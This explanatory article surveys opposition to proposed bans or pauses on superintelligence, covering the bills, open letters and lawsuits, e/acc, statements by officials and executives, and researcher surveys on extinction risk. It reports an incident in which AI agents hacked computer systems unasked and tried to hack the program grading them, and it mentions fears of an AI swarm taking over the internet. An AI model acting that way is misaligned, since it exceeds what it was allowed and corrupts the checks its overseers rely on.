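# Accelerationist and tech-industry opposition to banning superintelligence

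## What a ban would prohibit and who opposes it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and a few legislators have asked governments to stop them, with some seeking a pause of several months and others a permanent ban. Venture capitalists, technology companies, think tanks and members of the Trump administration have argued against these proposals. Other opponents are not eager for faster AI development and object only to one particular ban.

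### Terms

The definition above comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal of October 2025. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the AI blogger Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reprints the text. President Trump uses the word differently. He said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When he adds that whoever wins superintelligence wins, he appears to mean AI in general.

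Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold than superintelligence: AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether it already exists. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested the company's new model, Astra, might qualify. Three weeks after his remark, in late September 2026, Roll Call still described AGI as theoretical. The distinction matters for drafting a ban. The sponsors' summary of their bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the word "superintelligence" to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI.

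Supporters of a ban would still allow tool AI, which is built to do bounded tasks under human direction, such as a program that looks for fractures in X-rays and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist. A ban would forbid a single system that could read X-rays better than any radiologist, out-argue any lawyer, break into computers more skilfully than any hacker, and design its own successor. Today's general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, fall somewhere between these examples, and much of the dispute over how to word a ban is about them.

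A ban is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, either permanent or lifted only when stated conditions are met. A pause is a temporary halt to training AI above some level of capability. Pacing means slowing the development of the most capable models, by agreement or by rule, without stopping it.

Pacing now has wide support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs (companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each lab, labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and speed limits, and governments to seek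 terms with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September.

None of this amounts to support for a ban. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that progress would remain rapid, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Still, pacing is closer to prohibition than it sounds. Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. The principles for legislation proposed in his second essay, from November, include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A binding limit of that kind would block one of the most likely routes to superintelligence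 while it was in force.

### The proposals under attack

The earliest proposal was a pause, put forward by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Products already on the market would have stayed there. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that "more powerful" could be defined by computation, with the pause applying to training runs above a set amount. Lawmakers have since used such thresholds to decide when legal requirements apply. The institute also argued that six months was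 too short for other countries to catch up, which is reasonable but does not address the same worry about a longer halt.

The Statement on Superintelligence, from the same institute, is much shorter and goes further. Its signatories want governments to prohibit work on superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 134,000 people have now signed. The statement does not specify a duration, a country, a method of enforcement or who would decide that a consensus exists.

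Supporters see this vagueness as an advantage. Mowshowitz treats the Statement as a way to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, with the policy to be worked out later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But the Statement still calls for a prohibition until developers can meet two conditions, and that prohibition would be hard to lift if scientists continue to disagree.

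Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it in full on 23 September. The act would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. It would also direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

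In the newest attempt, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

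Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit with the opposite complaint, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

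| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI labs, by choice or by government order |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence; until rules exist for advanced AI | Developers under US law, with treaties to follow |
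| Lawsuit, November 2026 | New AI models | As a court might order | The companies sued |

An objection that defeats one of these proposals can be irrelevant to another. The argument that China would overtake a country that stopped is strong against the lawsuit, which could bind only the American companies being sued, and against the bill for as long as no treaty accompanied it. The argument loses most of its force against a restriction that rival countries adopted together, but someone would then have to monitor every country's data centres, and critics fear whoever did the monitoring. The loss from delay also varies between proposals. Economists could at least try to estimate the loss from a six-month wait, but nobody knows how much would be lost under a permanent ban, which would give up everything that superintelligence could do and tool AI could not.

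### The opponents

Accelerationism, in the debate over AI, is the view that AI progress should go as fast as possible because it does more good than harm. Its online movement is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement's earliest known trace is a newsletter that four pseudonymous authors published in May 2022. One of them wrote as "Beff Jezos", and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name e/acc plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about human extinction from AI. Followers of e/acc call such people "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers", a disparaging word for those who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe.

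The founders of e/acc borrow from the physicist Jeremy England a thermodynamic theory of the origin of life, in which living things are a means by which the universe increases entropy. They infer that civilisation ought to spread and use ever more energy, and that it will do so through AGI. The inference is weak, because what people should want does not follow from a physical tendency. The movement's political claims do not depend on it, and they have spread much more widely. The first is that the risk of extinction is negligible, and the second is that even if it were not, many AIs competing in an open market would be safer than AI under the control of governments.

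Venture investors gave the movement its public standing. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, and newspapers treated Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" as a statement of the movement's views. Investors argue from growth and seldom from entropy, and they own shares in the companies that a ban would restrain.

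Chip and technology companies have a similar stake. Nvidia sells the processors on which labs train their models, so a halt to ever larger training runs would threaten its sales. Smaller AI developers have a different complaint. Amodei proposed that the leading labs coordinate, with the government's help, on safety standards and speed. Huamani and Chan reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be writing the rules for everyone. Gomez was objecting to pacing, which would have affected his own company. The industry is therefore divided, with the largest labs asking for restraint that some of their competitors and suppliers do not want.

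On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Reason, a libertarian magazine whose publisher also runs a policy institute, also oppose a ban. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argued more narrowly that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw.

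The Trump administration has opposed most new restrictions on AI at home and abroad. Trump has denounced what he calls a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and describes AI as a race against China. Forkast reported that in early September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios co-hosted talks where all the G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators just for AI. But Swenson notes that Trump has also expressed openness to more guardrails.

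Other opponents of a ban are not accelerationists. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, repeats the point and grants that a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral.

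Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump White House on AI, objects to the 2025 Statement for nearly the opposite reason. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to a prohibition that lasts until someone proves the technology safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He also thought that enforcement would require a global body with dangerous powers. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent, and he may be right. Even so, a sponsor who added an end date to satisfy Marcus would face Ball's objection.

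People also disagree about timing. Amodei thinks slowing down makes sense now but that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. The Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban in September, when its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, the group joined the suit to stop five companies from developing new models.

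### Six objections

Opponents rely on six objections, often several at once.

1. Fear of catastrophe from AI is "doomerism", speculation without evidence. Surveys of researchers, forecasts and records of incidents can show how well founded the fear is, though they cannot settle the odds of something that has never happened.

2. Restrictions would serve the biggest companies, which can afford to comply and would face fewer rivals; economists call this regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Lobbying and donation records, set beside the companies' public positions, show who has paid to promote restrictions and who has paid to defeat them.

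3. Delay would cost lives and wealth, because advanced AI could cure diseases and raise incomes. Economic models can weigh those gains against a risk of extinction, provided that they separate what needs superintelligence from what tool AI could supply.

4. A ban would hand the lead to China. Game theory can identify the conditions under which racing is the better choice, and measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models, together with Beijing's own statements, can help to show whether those conditions hold.

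5. No one can define superintelligence in law without also outlawing useful AI that people already have. The way to test this is to read an actual bill against existing systems.

6. Enforcing a ban would take surveillance and concentrated power more dangerous than the technology itself. Here the best evidence is the record of earlier prohibitions, on weapons and on risky kinds of research: how much intrusion they required, and how often states cheated.

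## What investors and officials have said since 2023

The argument against slowing AI first reached a large audience in June 2023, when the main proposal was the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause. Investors, chip executives and officials have since repeated it against increasingly ambitious proposals.

### Andreessen's two texts

On 6 June 2023 Marc Andreessen posted *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on his firm's website. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. He argued against the fear of AI in general and against any regulation that fear might lead to. He answered the question of whether AI will kill everyone by saying that AI is a technology like any other, which people own and control, and that robots come to life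 and turn on their makers only in films. He also complained that people who predict catastrophe offer nothing to test, and asked what would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

Andreessen's demand for a test is fair, but it also applies to his own belief that people will stay in control, for which he proposes no test. A danger may be large even if nobody knows how to measure it.

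In the essay, Andreessen divides the people raising the alarm into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the believers who supported the prohibition of alcohol in America on moral grounds and the criminals who supported it because they made money from it. He finds the position of AI's Baptists so extreme that he will "question their motives as well". He ends with China and Ronald Reagan's Cold War line "We win, they lose", according to Guzman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*.

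Four months later, on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Many of its sentences begin "We believe", and most of it concerns markets, energy and growth. Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and lists Beff Jezos first among his patron saints. Under the heading "The Enemy", he describes a six-decade campaign of demoralisation against technology and lists "existential risk" first among its names, ahead of sustainability and tech ethics. He opposes "any deceleration of AI", which would include a pause, pacing or a ban, and says the deaths it would cause are "a form of murder".

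The manifesto differs from the June essay in two ways. Andreessen now says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, although in June he had attacked people's motives. He also expects much more of the technology. He foresees an "intelligence takeoff" and wants to join intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". Supporters of a ban fear something very similar. Andreessen expects it to end in abundance because humans will always be "the masters of technology", which he states as another of his beliefs. As in June, he raises the threat of foreign rivals, warning that technologically weak democracies lose to autocracies.

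### Washington and Nvidia, 2025 to early 2026

Vice President J.D. Vance made a similar argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He was opposing excessive regulation, mainly Europe's, rather than a ban on superintelligence. He thought such regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

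The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. Its introduction is signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They set the goal of "global AI dominance" and wrote that "The AI race is America's to win", according to the copy on Chiang's website. The plan is less dismissive of danger than Vance's speech. Officials who disliked the word "safety" were still willing to support some of the work that safety researchers do. The plan gives priority to evaluating models, to biosecurity and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, according to the summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

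In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He was disputing a forecast rather than a particular bill. As he described it, the forecast was that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said the leading models had instead bunched together, with companies overtaking one another at each release.

His evidence was good, but it doesn't support everything he concluded from it. If the leading models are close together, no single company has pulled far ahead, though all of them could still be improving very fast. The case for a ban depends far more on how capable AI becomes and whether anyone can control it than on how many companies build it.

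Two months later the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, and Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Sacks returned to the subject of the AI race in January 2026, warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States could lose it by over-regulating.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly criticized warnings of AI doom. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he said respected people had done damage with a "doomer narrative" that frightened away the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. He also said that companies should not ask governments for more regulation, and that executives who did so had conflicts of interest. He said no researcher had any reasonable prospect of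 building what he called "God AI", and that if it came at all, it would come on a biblical timescale.

### September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Two things had persuaded him to call for a slower pace. One was the start of recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made AI advance far faster since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

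He wanted to spend the time gained on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated plan would provide that time without the United States losing its lead. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which he compared to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks.

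Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Sam Altman said the same day that they shared Amodei's concerns. Altman added that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons.

NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports the official replies, which began on the Sunday. At his golf resort in Ireland, Trump said that the warnings were exaggerated and spread by "negative forces", which he did not name. He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that there should be no moratorium, because China would then overtake the United States, and that the companies should take the lead in making AI safer. Sacks, by now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to "go ahead" and slow down if they were frightened.

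By Monday Trump had dropped the concession about guardrails. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, noted that China's Foreign Ministry had criticised the calls for a slowdown that same day, which counts against his claim that China was pleased. Trump also phoned Huang during an on-stage interview at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speakerphone that an AI takeover was a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over".

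In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) traces this language to a story already circulating among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley that somebody had manufactured the panic. Sacks had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his fellow podcasters had suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the elections. Trump also asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies. If the regulations would do that, the companies are not seeking them out of simple self-interest, which is the motive other opponents of regulation assume.

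On 22 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the General Assembly by asking for "responsible pacing" of AI and additional safeguards. A UN scientific panel had just reported a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Less than an hour later, Trump rejected "a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone had once predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, identified the climate warning as a 2018 UN report, which was about the danger of long-term warming beyond 1.5°C. Even an accurate example of a failed prediction would reveal little about AI. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) presented the speech as a firm refusal of international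 supervision. Yet in the same month the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Trump seems to object to a global regulator, which leaves room for a deal with a single rival.

On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". By 28 September, Amodei had been to a private dinner with the president at the White House, according to *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026).

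On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called it voluntary. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance argued the same day for working with AI companies instead of regulating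 them.

The Accord in effect adopts the evaluators from Amodei's first step but leaves out the slowing. Basu summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Still, it is more than one would expect from a president who had called the fear of AI a hoax two weeks earlier. Trump may believe that a robot takeover is a fantasy and also that companies whose agents break into other people's computers need auditing. The two beliefs are consistent, and the second does not support a ban.

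Statements like these don't show whether the speakers are sincere. Huang, who had spent months attacking talk of doom, sat beside Trump at the signing and said that "Safety is how trust is earned". He may have changed his mind, meant something milder by "safety" than Amodei does, or said what suited the occasion. The same doubt applies to the other side. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that his company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is also weak evidence of what its executives believe. Readers can still check whether the speakers addressed the actual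 proposal and whether their statements on different days are consistent.

### Superintelligence or all AI

Supporters of a ban often complain that critics accuse them of wanting to stop AI, when they want to prohibit only superintelligence. The table lists five of the statements beside the proposals that were current at the time.

| Speaker and date | What others had proposed | What the speaker argued against |
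|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, June 2023 | A six-month pause, and regulation | Panic about AI, and rules that might follow from it |
| Vance, February 2025 | Regulation, mainly in Europe | Excessive regulation |
| Krishnan, October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions are met | Stopping AI |
| Johnson, 13 September 2026 | Pacing, with training to continue | A moratorium, and hurried legislation |
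| Trump, 22 September 2026 | Pacing and more safeguards | Global control of AI |

Only Krishnan's remark fits the complaint exactly, because it plainly misdescribes the Statement. The signatories begin by granting that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and they ask to prohibit only superintelligence. Johnson's reply is a milder case. He rejected a moratorium even though Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting, but he may have been following an interviewer's wording. Vance and Andreessen did not misdescribe a ban, because neither was discussing one. The complaint is therefore justified less often than supporters of a ban suggest. More often, officials have been opposing regulation of any kind, and they see a ban as just the most extreme example.

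Some of the proposals do reach beyond superintelligence, including the 2023 letter and the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes a pause on advanced AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation exaggerated when it described the bill as a ban on advances in AI, but the description has some basis.

The "Stop AI" slogan also has a serious argument behind it. Labs are trying to reach superintelligence by making general-purpose models more capable, so a law against superintelligence may have to restrict work on those models. Dean Ball's worry about how research could continue under the Statement is a version of this argument. But using the slogan to describe the Statement assumes that the prohibition would have to stop useful AI too. To establish this, a critic would have to say which useful systems the prohibition would cover and why no narrower wording could exempt them.

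Amodei treats a halt to all AI development and a ban on superintelligence as one question. In his November essay he calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The benefits are a strong reason not to halt all AI, but a weaker reason not to ban superintelligence alone, because tool AI could supply some of them, though how many is an open question. The concern about authoritarian states applies mainly to a ban that those states had not joined. His belief that AI can be built safely applies directly to superintelligence, and the Statement's signatories want scientists to agree on that claim before anyone proceeds.

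### From "not soon" to "whoever wins"

Opponents of a ban can also seem to have changed their argument. In August 2025 Sacks said that the predicted leap to superintelligence had not happened. By September 2026 the president was saying that whoever won superintelligence would win.

The dates do not support a clean switch from one view to the other, since the same people held both at about the same time. Andreessen wrote about beating China in June 2023 and predicted a takeoff that October. Sacks put his name to a plan for winning the AI race only weeks before he said the forecasts of a rapid takeoff were wrong. Huang said in November 2025 that it was vital for America to win by racing ahead, and two months later he said "God AI" was a biblical timescale away.

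Part of the change also comes from Trump's renaming of the technology. On 13 and 14 September he was still saying that whoever wins *AI* wins, and on 29 September he ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The later slogan should therefore not be read as an admission that machines which outperform all humans are close. He had not previously predicted that they were far away, either. His remark that the robots would not take over was about control, not timing.

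The two views are compatible if the race is for ordinary AI. A country could gain a great deal in productivity, exports and military strength by having the best AI systems and the most customers for them, even if superintelligence never arrived. Huang seems to have meant this kind of race, since he spoke of winning over the world's software developers. But wanting to win that race is not a reason to oppose a ban confined to superintelligence. If superintelligence is many decades off, banning it now would sacrifice very little. Opponents who think it is that far off have to object to something else about the ban, for instance that it would accidentally cover ordinary AI or would need intrusive enforcement.

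The race argument is a reason against such a ban, at least an American one, if superintelligence is near and would give its owner a decisive advantage. But anyone who makes this argument can no longer offer the reassurance that superintelligence is not coming, and needs another reason to think the winner could control it. Trump has offered only the assurance about robots. Andreessen's reason in 2023 was that AI is not alive and does not want anything. However, the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which were not alive either, attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack.

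## The charge of doomerism against surveys, forecasts and incidents

The word "doomer" usually implies three claims about the fear of AI catastrophe: that hardly any serious experts share it, that rich donors manufactured it, and that its predictions have already failed. All three can be checked, and the evidence supports some more than others.

### How many researchers share the fear

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers on and off since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports its 2024 round, in which all 1,580 respondents had published at leading AI venues. Most were academics with no company affiliation, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment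 of the human species", and 72% said safety research should have a higher priority. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so a 10% answer does not mean a 10% chance that everyone dies.

A year earlier, 2,778 researchers had taken part. Those who got the same question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some of the apparent jump in concern between the two rounds may come from the wording, because AI Impacts used several versions of the question in 2023, and one of them had a median of 10%.

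Critics have attacked the response rate, since only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 replied, and worried people may have been more likely to do so. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that she paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People that indifferent to the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise alarm about it.

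This supports the median better than it supports the share of researchers who gave high numbers. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI to found an AI alignment nonprofit, roughly estimated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond, the share giving at least a 10% chance in 2023 would fall from about 40% to 20%. The same correction would cut a 2024 figure of 50% to 25%. Christiano is himself among the worried, but the arithmetic is sound, and a quarter of a research field is too large a minority to call a fringe.

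O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to the question itself. They think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and they note that the organisation asking it focuses on existential risk. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) each came up more often. Most of the researchers (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

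Opponents of a ban can fairly cite these results, but the results do not contradict Grace's. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of disaster in some later decade may still worry most about the fraud and propaganda that AI makes possible today. The newer survey is also no more representative. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. Dismissing Grace's survey for its 15% response rate would therefore mean dismissing this one too.

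The two surveys most likely mean that many AI researchers regard catastrophe as a real possibility but few regard it as the main problem. Some critics of the industry have the same priorities. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Lennard is arguing about what to address first, and has no wish to speed up AI.

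Both surveys are also two years old. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The figure doesn't separate the two positions, so it doesn't show how many would support a ban. Christiano's own language has become more urgent. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he now thinks there is a real chance that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with disastrous results. Experts on a standing forecasting panel were more optimistic in spring 2026, when 57.5% expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute,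 2026).

Unease about AI is common among the public. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, which is closer to pacing than to a ban.

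The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of doom as below 0.01%, and that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as 99.9%. LeCun has argued for years that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because they understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan well. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals.

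Many researchers have shared LeCun's doubts about method. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But this is a reason to expect superintelligence later or by another route, and LeCun is looking for a better route. His point about dominance is more reassuring, though incomplete, because a system could do enormous damage without seeking power, while pursuing a task somebody gave it.

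Experts may disagree so widely because many have never studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This makes it less reassuring that most experts are calm, but the people who know those concepts best often took up the subject because they were already worried.

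### Donors and public opinion

In November 2025 Sacks attributed American distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She puts their combined spending at more than $1 billion. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder. It has since become Coefficient Giving, as Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* notes.

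The donors and the groups are real, and some of the groups run publicity campaigns. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation had teamed up with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. However, Weiss-Blatt's billion is her total for efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, and much of that is research, such as the technical work on alignment that Open Philanthropy has funded. Someone who dislikes the donors' politics may object to those grants as well, but funding research into how models fail is not an effective way to frighten the public.

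Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" for science and growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them. This answers the accusation that the funder is hostile to technology, but not the accusation that its grants changed public opinion. One of its grantmakers, lukeprog, comes closer to answering the second in *lukeprog's quick takes*, where he writes that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, not from splashy public communications. His account makes mass propaganda less likely, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who suspects a hidden network, since it still describes influence behind the scenes.

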